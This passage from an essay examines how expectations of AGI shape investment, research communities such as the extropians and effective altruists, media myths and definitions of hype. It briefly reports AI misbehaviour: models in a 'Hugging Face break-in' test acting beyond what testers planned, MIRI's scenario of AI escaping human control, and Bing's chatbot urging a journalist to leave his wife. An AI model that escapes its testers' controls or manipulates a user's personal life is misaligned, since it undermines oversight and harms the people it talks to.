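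Some of this money pays for computers to serve existing customers. Reuters, citing one source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026), reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). New Left Review cites a JP Morgan calculation that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue every year in perpetuity to earn a 10% return on the planned investment. That is equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. On these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together have about a fifth of the revenue needed. Other companies sell AI too, so the shortfall is smaller than this suggests, but much of the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

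That growth could come without AGI, from more people paying for systems much like today's. Only investment that would lose money unless machines could take over a large part of human work really depends on a future system. Nobody can identify that investment by looking at a data centre, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Public statements help a little. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, with a planned $500 billion over four years, they said they looked forward to building AGI. But they would also need many of the project's computers for an ordinary business that was growing quickly.

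New Left Review's case is stronger on how companies finance one another. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's purchases then look like independent evidence of demand, even though Nvidia supplied some of the money. Van Lente and Rip describe a similar process, in which each party's commitment gives the next a reason to commit.

The essay is less convincing about Meta's $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. Bondholders are to provide most of the money, and the essay infers from this that Meta wants protection in case superintelligence never comes. But the essay also says Meta is guaranteeing a long lease, which would leave the company with much of the risk. The claim that business use of AI may be slowing also looks weaker now. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their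 use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. However, the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%, so the essay's doubts about the benefits are better supported.

If expectations fall, the boom may leave less behind than earlier ones did. Railway companies left tracks that later owners could use, but almost three-quarters of the cost of a data centre goes on IT equipment, mostly chips that owners must replace frequently. According to New Left Review, lenders to data centres typically expect to refinance the whole loan after five to seven years, when the original chips may be almost worthless.

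Governments mostly justify their support by pointing to a rival. An article in New Left Review predicts that technology companies will present victory over China as a matter of survival if they need more help. The US government had already adopted the language of a race in its July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*. Joly says that European promoters of new technology have long used the fear of falling behind in the same way. A government that believes it is in a race finds it hard to wait for better evidence because it fears that its rival will get ahead.

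The comparison with Japan has limits, because Americans in 1983 feared what Japan planned to build, whereas Chinese companies already sell capable models. But the United States and China may not be racing towards the same thing. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for the use of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Britain's plan of January 2025 called for a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. A government could want all of this without expecting AGI. Published targets don't reveal everything a government is doing, but these are poor evidence that China has staked its economy on superintelligence.

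### When belief changes the outcome

Moore's law is the best-known case of an expectation that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected pace to every two years. From 1992 American chip companies drew up a common roadmap of what each part of the industry had to achieve to keep up, and companies in Asia and Europe joined them later in the decade. Like the workshop that Möllering studied, the roadmap let each firm plan around the others, but it did so across a whole industry and years ahead. Joly objects to calling this a law because the word suggests that the future is inescapable, when people have to keep paying for it.

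The roadmap also shows that an industry's belief in a forecast doesn't guarantee that it will come true. The 2001 edition forecast chips running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. The industry planned for that too, but the faster chips ran too hot, and ordinary processors stayed at around 3 or 4 gigahertz. Engineers meanwhile kept fitting more transistors onto them. The same companies had believed the forecasts for both speed and transistor numbers, so belief can't explain why only the second came true. The roadmap didn't start the doubling either. It was already under way when Moore described it, 27 years before the first edition, so at most the roadmap kept it going for longer.

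Expectations can also turn people against a technology. Joly thinks bigger promises provoke stronger reactions, citing genetically modified crops. Their promoters said the crops would end world hunger, and opponents answered that hunger comes from poverty and politics and that small farmers couldn't afford the seeds. Promoters also tended to tell investors the technology was revolutionary while telling a worried public it was nothing unusual. People who heard both messages became suspicious. With nanotechnology, predictions that self-copying machines would reduce the world to "grey goo" drew attention to a danger that had little to do with what researchers were doing.

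AI companies themselves voice many of the fears about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, though partly because of what their models had already done. If fear of superintelligence leads to longer delays, forecasters who gave early dates will be wrong even if they judged the technology correctly.

It is hard to show that belief in AGI brings AGI closer, because good results increase both belief and investment. Spending that rises along with capabilities is therefore weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a case in which people invested with little to go on except the promise, then got results that others with the same knowledge but less belief failed to get.

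OpenAI's early history suggests that belief in AGI made today's language models arrive sooner. Its backers pledged $1 billion in December 2015, when no existing system resembled AGI and the organisation had nothing to sell. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, after testing it mainly on translation. Anyone could use it, but OpenAI committed most heavily to making it bigger, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. This is only one comparison, however, and belief alone can't explain why OpenAI did this before Google, which owned DeepMind, whose founders had believed in AGI since 2010.

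## Communities organised around the arrival of machine intelligence

Several founders and early funders of DeepMind and OpenAI had contact with a small community that began on mailing lists in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities, and many expected machines to overtake people within their lifetimes. Over the next three decades, they and their successors built institutes, charities and careers around that expectation. Scholars have compared the community to a religion, described its hopes as a myth and traced its ideas to eugenics.

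### From a mailing list to the laboratories

The best-known list was called "extropians", after an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism. Its members included Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson and a self-taught young writer named Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to a Wikipedia passage that *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces. (Extropy Chat, which people often confuse with it, is the successor that the list's members set up after technical trouble, as a comment on the same page explains.)

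The members were all interested in machine intelligence but did not agree on when it would arrive. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks arguing with Vernor Vinge about the singularity, including whether people could understand posthumans. Two years later Molloy (2000) posted a text to the list in which experts' estimates of the time until the singularity ranged from 10 to 140 years.

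Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think clearly about technologies too far beyond the ones they knew. He ranked technologies by "shock level" and started a mailing list called SL4 for the highest level. A member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, recalls wild ideas of all kinds on SL4, but says that "the big one was AGI". Some messages were more practical, such as one in March 2000 in which Greg A, who ran a software company, recommended an automated telephone service that he rated as highly as a high-school intern. Yudkowsky meant the levels to measure what a person could consider calmly, but he later noticed that nearly everyone used them to measure what people found fascinating.

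In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote of the future he described, "I intend to spend my life making it real." In July 2000 he and his supporters created the Singularity Institute to build a machine intelligence. He later decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to control it, though he still thought the singularity could happen. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to warn against the kind of machine it had set out to build.

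The investor Peter Thiel gave money to the institute. DeepMind's founders approached him through the institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first backers. Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AI companies to stop, but the remark fits what else is known about the period.

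### Careers, money and research

The early extropians had little money. Max More, one of their leaders, recalls in a comment at Roots of Progress that they were organising before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". He later spent a decade running a cryonics organisation, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

Much of the later money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their donations and careers. The argument for spending on AI risk assumes that future people matter as much as those alive now. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, which is more than most charities can hope to save. The argument doesn't depend on AGI being near, but a near date makes the work urgent and makes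 today's research more likely to apply to the machine that arrives. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about extinction, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, names four mechanisms that spread these ideas among researchers: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student who worries about AI can find a career adviser, colleagues and a prize competition within one community. Members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the research, says this ensures them a continuing voice in debates about AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the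 literary scholar O’Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, on how effective altruists can "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

The expectation also affects what people study, because safety researchers have to choose a kind of machine to work on before it exists. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) therefore began by asking researchers whether there would be a human-level AI and what the first one would probably look like. The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. MIRI's early theorists imagined a machine that pursued a formally defined goal, and they said little about language models. O'Sullivan calls their work "utterly disconnected" from how AI developed, though he grants that it clarified questions about control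 that later researchers used. Working mostly outside universities freed the community from academic baggage, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence spreads because a rich movement has paid for it, not because experts broadly agree that it is urgent. The money certainly helped, but Geoffrey Hinton did not need it to speak out. Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI after new language models changed his mind about how soon it might overtake people.

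O'Sullivan also thinks that the laboratories' talk of saving humanity is a cover for profit. His main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within days. This is good evidence that money and loyalty to Altman mattered more than the board's authority, but the board members who gave up their seats had been acting against the investors' interests. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also slowed those companies down in a race, which is hard to explain if their safety work is only "theatre".

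### Religion and myth

Critics often call these communities a cult. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008). Apocalyptic believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. Geraci found the same three features in popular books on robotics and AI. The people who write them are frustrated by the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world, and expect to copy their minds into machines, which would make them cleverer and, since a copy can be copied again, immortal. His leading examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

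The comparison helps to explain why a technical forecast can give people a purpose in life, and why they feel so strongly about it. It fits Moravec and Kurzweil well but Brockman badly, because he predicts a machine that does almost any intellectual task on a computer, which doesn't require anyone to leave their body. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same dream of escaping the body among the present-day successors of Moravec and Kurzweil. The comparison only partly fits today's "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity. They share the expectation of catastrophe, but those who think it almost certain expect neither a heaven nor new bodies, so two of Geraci's three features are missing.

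*Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract in ThePrint from a later book by Geraci, traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. If the expectation of machine intelligence depended on that theology, it should come less naturally to people outside Christian cultures. But the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has named AGI as his goal, and the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project wanted to build machines that could reason, though they promised no one immortality. These examples are only weak evidence against Geraci, because Chinese engineers may have picked up the goal from Americans, but they suggest that people can expect machine intelligence without the theology.

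The media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore prefer the word "myth". In *Imagining the thinking machine* they examined how Scientific American and New Scientist, two magazines for scientifically minded readers, wrote about AI up to 1975. They started with 1,240 articles from the first and about 600 from the second, and read about 100 from each closely. Writers borrowed words from biology and psychology to describe machines. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. Writers also treated whatever machines couldn't yet do as something they would do soon. They argued constantly about whether a machine could think, which kept the idea in public discussion.

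C. Dianne Martin blamed journalists for the image of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine" and credited computer scientists with trying to correct it. Natale and Ballatore later found leading researchers promoting the same image in their own articles. Their study covered only the articles they considered most relevant, so it can't show how common such claims were, but it does show that some of the exaggeration came from researchers.

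*Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023) follows the myth through repeated failures and revivals. The theory is hard to test, because if success, failure and criticism can all keep a myth alive, it isn't clear what would end it. The three patterns also turn up in predictions that came true. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as if they were elements of a logical machine, and today's neural networks descend from that analogy.

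Natale and Ballatore quote the media scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". They also follow the principle of symmetry, a rule from the sociology of science under which researchers explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. A historian who follows it would explain belief in flying machines in the same way as belief in perpetual motion. This is a sensible way to study believers, but it can't show which of the two machines would work.

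### The "TESCREAL" genealogy

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the desire to build AGI comes from seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They call these the "TESCREAL bundle", after the initials. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

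Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). Early eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and from the 1990s genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share this ancestry, many members, and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. They also find the eugenicists' prejudices in the movement, including a preoccupation with IQ. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, adds on its own page of the same name that the language of "safety" helps AGI's builders escape responsibility for harm they are already doing.

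Parts of this are well supported. The same people do appear repeatedly, from the extropians list to the institutes and their donors. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to that list in the 1990s. Gebru and Torres also name backers such as Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and they estimate that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

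The claim that these ideologies drive the race is weaker. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, already aimed at machines that could solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. Globaia, in an outline of the TESCREAL paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. So researchers wanted general machine intelligence decades before there was an organised transhumanist movement. Tens of billions of dollars is also small beside the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. The ideologies could still have influenced the race through founders and early donors, in which case the theory explains the years around 2010 to 2015 much better than 2026.

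Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the origins of transhumanism. Engineers can test a machine that has a defined job, they say, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so such a system can't be made safe. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support, since the models did something in a test that their testers hadn't planned for.

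### What members reply

A common objection to the TESCREAL label is that the people it covers disagree too much to share it. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* criticises it for blaming everyone in a varied group for the worst of its members. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which MIRI itself published, records one real disagreement. Yudkowsky argued that one AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to be spread over many systems and firms. Hanson's scenario would leave more time to react and make a single ruler less likely.

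Torres argues that even effective altruists and their opponents the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". This is fair insofar as both groups think superhuman machines are possible, but unfair on the question of what to do, because effective altruists want strict controls and effective accelerationists want none.

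Members also point out that they publish models and probabilities, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did with "AI 2027". Religious predictions of the end of the world seldom include a median date and a range. But Ahmed and colleagues count forecasting among the ways the community passes on its ideas. Forecasts can spread between friends as easily as religious beliefs, and forecasters who have read one another's work don't provide independent opinions.

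Transhumanists' best reply to Geraci's comparison is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. But the comparison can affect how much their belief counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transhumanists would have a 90% chance of expecting AGI soon if it were near, and an 80% chance if it weren't, because they find the idea so attractive. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near should move only to 53% on learning that transhumanists expect it. An outsider can still check their arguments without considering why anyone finds them attractive.

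### Three manifestos

Gebru's institute also has a vision of the future. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: the institute's research philosophy, MIRI's statement of the danger from AI and, for the accelerationists, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same four questions of each text.

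| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future does it describe? | Superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humanity | Technology brings growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who matters in society? | Governments that could act together, because laboratories aren't taking the danger seriously | Entrepreneurs, whom regulators hold back | Communities that share in research and get paid for it |
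| What is technology's role? | AI takes over research and escapes human control | It can solve any material problem | It is always political, and sometimes people shouldn't build it |
| What can people still do? | Create a global "off switch" | Leave markets free | Organise, redistribute power and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's solution. That is a strange kind of determinism, because a doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics thinks the patient's choice matters a great deal. The criticism applies better to the claim that only one solution will work. Andreessen, for example, rejects nearly every kind of regulation in advance.

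Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic thinking in government policy. Biden's 2023 executive order set special duties for developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which they take as a sign that officials equate more computing with more danger. Officials may just have wanted something they could measure. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order and called for American leadership in AI instead. In 15 months, federal policy had moved from a rule that MIRI might like to language closer to Andreessen's, mainly because of an election. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such visions reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved. Their comparison of three texts helps show what each camp takes for granted, but it can't show how much influence any camp has.

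### What reaches the public

Most people have never read a manifesto about AI, and many get their ideas about it from the news and films. *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a study of British news, finds that outlets raise expectations through the sources they choose and the comparisons they draw. It calls the result a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem able to solve nearly any problem. A reader who sees one story about a program that reads X-rays and another about a self-driving car might conclude that "AI" can do both. The study examined the news and not its readers, so it doesn't show how many of them draw that conclusion.

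Frightening stories can help a technology as much as hopeful ones. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) argues that a promise becomes more compelling to funders as it becomes more popular, whether people are enthusiastic or worried. He recalls a schoolboy of about 16 who asked him in 2017 whether he had seen *WALL-E*, the film in which robots do everything for idle humans. The boy thought machines would soon make everything he was learning useless.

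Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied the influence of such films more systematically. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of whom studied science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

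Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students easily described bad futures, such as robot uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third just named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. The good futures they described were mostly vague or modest, such as better healthcare, robots that wash the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and worry that people who can't picture a good future will find it hard to work towards one.

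Most of the students, however, thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant answers, but those dates are still far later than Brockman's "next couple of years". After ChatGPT appeared, students relied less on films and more on their own experience, and they worried more about misinformation and jobs. Each wave consisted of different students, so the study can't show that anyone changed their mind, and 60 students in one city don't represent the public. But it is evidence against the idea that science fiction makes people think AGI is about to arrive, since it gave these students images of AI that they placed in the distant future.

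Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Audétat's account of H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* shows why this would be a mistake. The novel imagined a war in the middle of the century fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and it encouraged him in the work that led him to warn of a German atomic bomb. Wells was more cautious when asked for a serious forecast in a 1924 interview, saying that practical uses of the new physics might take centuries.

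## What counts as hype

Wells's novel turned out closer to the truth than his careful forecast. Nobody would call the novel hype, because Wells didn't ask his readers to believe it. But suppose a businessman had read it in 1914 and raised money by promising an atomic power station within 40 years. He would have been right, since the Soviet Union connected one to its electricity grid in 1954. But he would have had almost no basis for the promise, because physicists in 1914 knew that atoms held a great deal of energy but had no idea how to release it at will. Whether his promise was hype depends on what the word means.

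### Three definitions

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Intemann (2022) defines hype as communication that exaggerates the benefits of a technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites unsupported conclusions. Unlike fraud, which usually involves a deliberate falsehood, hype can be accidental and contain nothing untrue. Her example is a 2016 Washington Post story about a stem cell treatment for stroke, with a headline saying the results had "stunned" Stanford researchers. The lead researcher warned against overselling the results, but he also told the paper that a 71-year-old wheelchair user was walking again. The trial was designed to test safety, not effectiveness, and had only 18 patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects. A stroke patient who read the story could easily have concluded that the treatment was safe and effective.

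Leaving things out can have the same effect. Journalists wrote many stories about star athletes who treated injuries with injections of platelet-rich plasma. Most didn't claim scientific evidence for the injections, but they also didn't mention that researchers had looked for such evidence in several trials without success.

Nearly every scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and Intemann thinks that whether this counts as hype depends partly on what the audience needs. A scientist applying for a grant can stress the promise of her work because the reviewers are experts who can check it, whereas most patients can't. Brown's *Hope Against Hype* (2003) reports a discussion group in which a man with Parkinson's disease made a similar distinction. He didn't mind researchers announcing a breakthrough in the *Lancet*, but he wanted them to tell the general public only when it was 12 to 18 months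 from use.

Whether a claim counts as hype also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In 2020 Donald Trump and other leaders promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 based on a few small studies. Lupus patients who needed the drug faced a shortage, and some people with Covid refused to join trials of other treatments.

To prove that a claim is hype in Intemann's sense, a critic must show what evidence existed when the speaker made it, what the audience was likely to conclude, and why the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. The critic doesn't have to prove anything about the speaker's motives. Counting how often journalists mention benefits and risks isn't enough. In one study of news about CRISPR gene editing, 61% of the articles discussed risks or concerns, but many of them raised concerns about designer babies, a distant prospect, when unintended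 edits were a more pressing danger.

Two people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether a claim is hype, because they disagree about which mistakes are worse. This happens easily with AGI, where the same date can be a promise or a warning. Intemann calls exaggerated warnings "alarmism" but thinks limited evidence can sometimes justify raising an alarm. She cites the biologist Patricia Hunt, who spoke out about a chemical in baby bottles after it damaged the eggs of her laboratory mice. By that reasoning, Kokotajlo would need less evidence than Altman to say that superintelligence could arrive by 2030. That is reasonable for deciding when governments should act, but presenting a date as a warning doesn't make it more likely to be right. Speakers can avoid most of this disagreement by stating a probability, since listeners can then decide for themselves whether a 20%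 chance is enough to act on.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), instead connect hype with how expectations rise and fall across a whole field and move people to act. A critic who uses the word in this sense needs a record over time, such as press coverage or investment that climbs steeply and then drops, but doesn't need to show that anyone's claims were false or unsupported. The boom in internet companies in the late 1990s qualifies, although the internet later transformed shopping. The critic can't be sure that a boom is hype until it has ended.

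Others use "hype" for deliberate promotion. The communication scholar Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, writes about "hypers", who exploit uncertainty about the future to win attention, followers and investment. He thinks they are bullshitting rather than lying, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense that they don't care whether what they say is true. Proving this would take evidence of the speaker's state of mind, such as private emails that express doubt about a claim the speaker makes confidently in public.

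Such evidence is rare, but interviews can come close. Between February and August 2020, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues interviewed 30 scientists, clinicians and others who worked with AI and robots in health care for *Beyond the hype* (2023). Many were sceptical of the excitement about AI, yet they also contributed to it, partly because big promises attract funding. One, who had spent an entire career on care robots, told the interviewers, "do not believe the hype, pay human carers more." The study can't show whether the heads of AI companies also promote technology they doubt.

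Some scholars combine all three meanings. *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025) defines hype as involving promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion. Bareis includes emotional staging, the spread of a promise through society, opportunism and implausibility. The danger is that a critic using these definitions may prove one part and assume the rest. For example, a frenzy is fairly easy to document, but people can also get into a frenzy about something that works.

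### Gartner's curve

The best-known picture of hype is a curve of expectations over time, which the consulting firm Gartner has used since the 1990s. Gartner's analysts place each new technology somewhere on the curve, and InterPARES Trust's *Hype Cycles 2013* quotes the firm's own account of its five stages. The curve begins with a "technology trigger", when a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. At the "peak of inflated expectations", there are some success stories and many failures, and most companies still haven't adopted the technology. Interest then falls into a "trough of disillusionment" as experiments disappoint. On the "slope of enlightenment", suppliers improve their products and customers learn what the technology is good for. The technology finally reaches the "plateau of productivity", where ordinary companies use it.

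Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for this pattern in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. This is a serious problem for the model. Gartner chose the technologies and judged their progress itself, so the curve should have been easiest to find in its records.

The last two stages also assume that the technology recovers, but many technologies never do. Drawing on van Lente's earlier work, Brown describes a different pattern. As problems mount, a technology's supporters make bigger promises to retain their backers, until they can't keep this up and expectations suddenly collapse. This happened to xenotransplantation in Britain, where the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the leading firm, Imutran, almost overnight.

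Another difficulty is that the curve's height represents people's hopes at the peak but their use of the technology on the plateau. The peak also has no fixed width, so an analyst can always explain a long boom as an unusually wide peak.

Some technologies probably survive disappointment better than others. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, cites van Lente and colleagues for the idea that technologies with vague or general uses support a wider range of expectations. He adds that they recover more easily than technologies with one narrow purpose, because promoters can attach the old promise to a new use. AI is among the most general technologies, so enthusiasm for it could return repeatedly whether or not AGI was getting closer.

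Sceptics therefore can't use the curve to predict a crash from what looks like a peak in AI, and enthusiasts can't use it after a crash to predict that the plateau is coming.

### Promises too distant to check

The sociologist Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI doesn't follow the usual hype cycle, in which investors hurry to act before an opportunity disappears and disappointment soon follows. In what he calls "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation in a future so vague and distant that their promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present". They describe AGI as near enough to justify spending money now but too far away for anyone to hold them to account. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, divided into "constitutive" ones about the technology itself and "consequential" ones about its effects on the world.

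| Group | Uncertainty | What nobody has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Conceptual | What "general" intelligence means |
| Constitutive | Application | What people would use AGI for |
| Constitutive | Temporal | When it will arrive |
| Constitutive | Value | How it would make money |
| Consequential | Governance | Who should control it, and how strictly |
| Consequential | Economic | Whether it would bring abundance or deepen inequality |
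| Consequential | Geopolitical | Whether it would let one country dominate the others |
| Consequential | Existential | Whether it would save humanity or destroy it |
| Consequential | Ethical | Whether its developers have a duty to hurry or to hold back |

The theory fits some promises very well. For example, nobody alive today will be able to check Hassabis's claim, quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves, that if AGI solves certain basic problems, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

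"Deep hype" fits claims dated 2027 or 2028 much less well, because those dates are neither vague nor distant. If Brockman's "next couple of years" ends in 2028 without AGI, everyone will be able to see that the prediction failed, though some may argue about his exact words. Several of Belsunces Gonçalves's own examples also have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks timelines often shift with funding and competition, but two people giving different dates doesn't show that either of them changed his prediction. One person moving his date back each time it got close would be better evidence. If Brockman says in 2028 that AGI is another couple of years away, and says the same in 2030, "deep hype" will describe the series of predictions better than it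 describes any one of them.

A dated prediction can also support an undated promise. An investor might put money into an AI company because its leaders say AGI will arrive by 2028 and end scarcity some time afterwards. If AGI arrived on time, the promise about scarcity could go unfulfilled for decades without being proved false.

Belsunces Gonçalves also goes beyond his own evidence. He says at one point that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but he has already called its feasibility controversial and cited researchers who think language models have achieved it. Uncertainty about whether AGI is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. He compares AGI to quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, which he says promoters also present as always just out of reach. Both technologies still fall short of their promoters' biggest promises, but they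 aren't fictions, because engineers have built small quantum computers and surgeons have implanted brain-computer interfaces in patients.

### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Bareis studied a shorter episode, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2024. He read the websites of six chatbots (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat), using an internet archive to see earlier versions. He also collected posts, essays and statements by 17 prominent figures, including Altman, Musk, Huang, Bostrom and Hinton. Finally, he searched the New York Times for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot", and narrowed more than 800 results by hand to 86 articles. He found four themes across the three sources.

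Bareis calls the first theme "strategic ignorance", meaning that companies presented programs that predict text as if they were sources of knowledge. OpenAI invited people on its page to "Ask me anything", although ChatGPT at first had no way to look anything up and often invented facts. This is his best evidence of hype in Intemann's sense, because many users couldn't have known how unreliable the answers were. But OpenAI had warned in its launch announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. He also notes that the pages for Gemini, WatsonX and Le Chat were more sober.

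Another theme is "the weird and eerie". In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Bareis argues that alarm at such behaviour drew as much attention to chatbots as admiration did. Under "the battle", he describes press coverage of the companies' rivalry as an arms race. He found this language more in the newspaper than among the companies' leaders, so at least part of the excitement came from journalists. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

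Bareis names the last theme "crossing the line of the normal", meaning talk of salvation or extinction. In 2023 many researchers and executives signed one open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and another that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis complains that these letters distracted people from misinformation and from the power of a few large companies. (Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" covers warnings that take a technology's exaggerated promises as true.)

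The study documents well the language people used about chatbots, but it is weak evidence that they didn't care about the truth. Published statements rarely show whether the speaker cares, and two of the 17 figures, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are researchers who would probably have given the same warnings if they sincerely believed them. Bareis also chose the articles and the people himself, so he can't say how common each theme was in the coverage as a whole.

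He recommends ignoring hypers, and says that anyone who does criticise them should attack their authority to speak, not the plausibility of their claims. This might deprive hypers of attention, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether their claims were right.

### Hard cases

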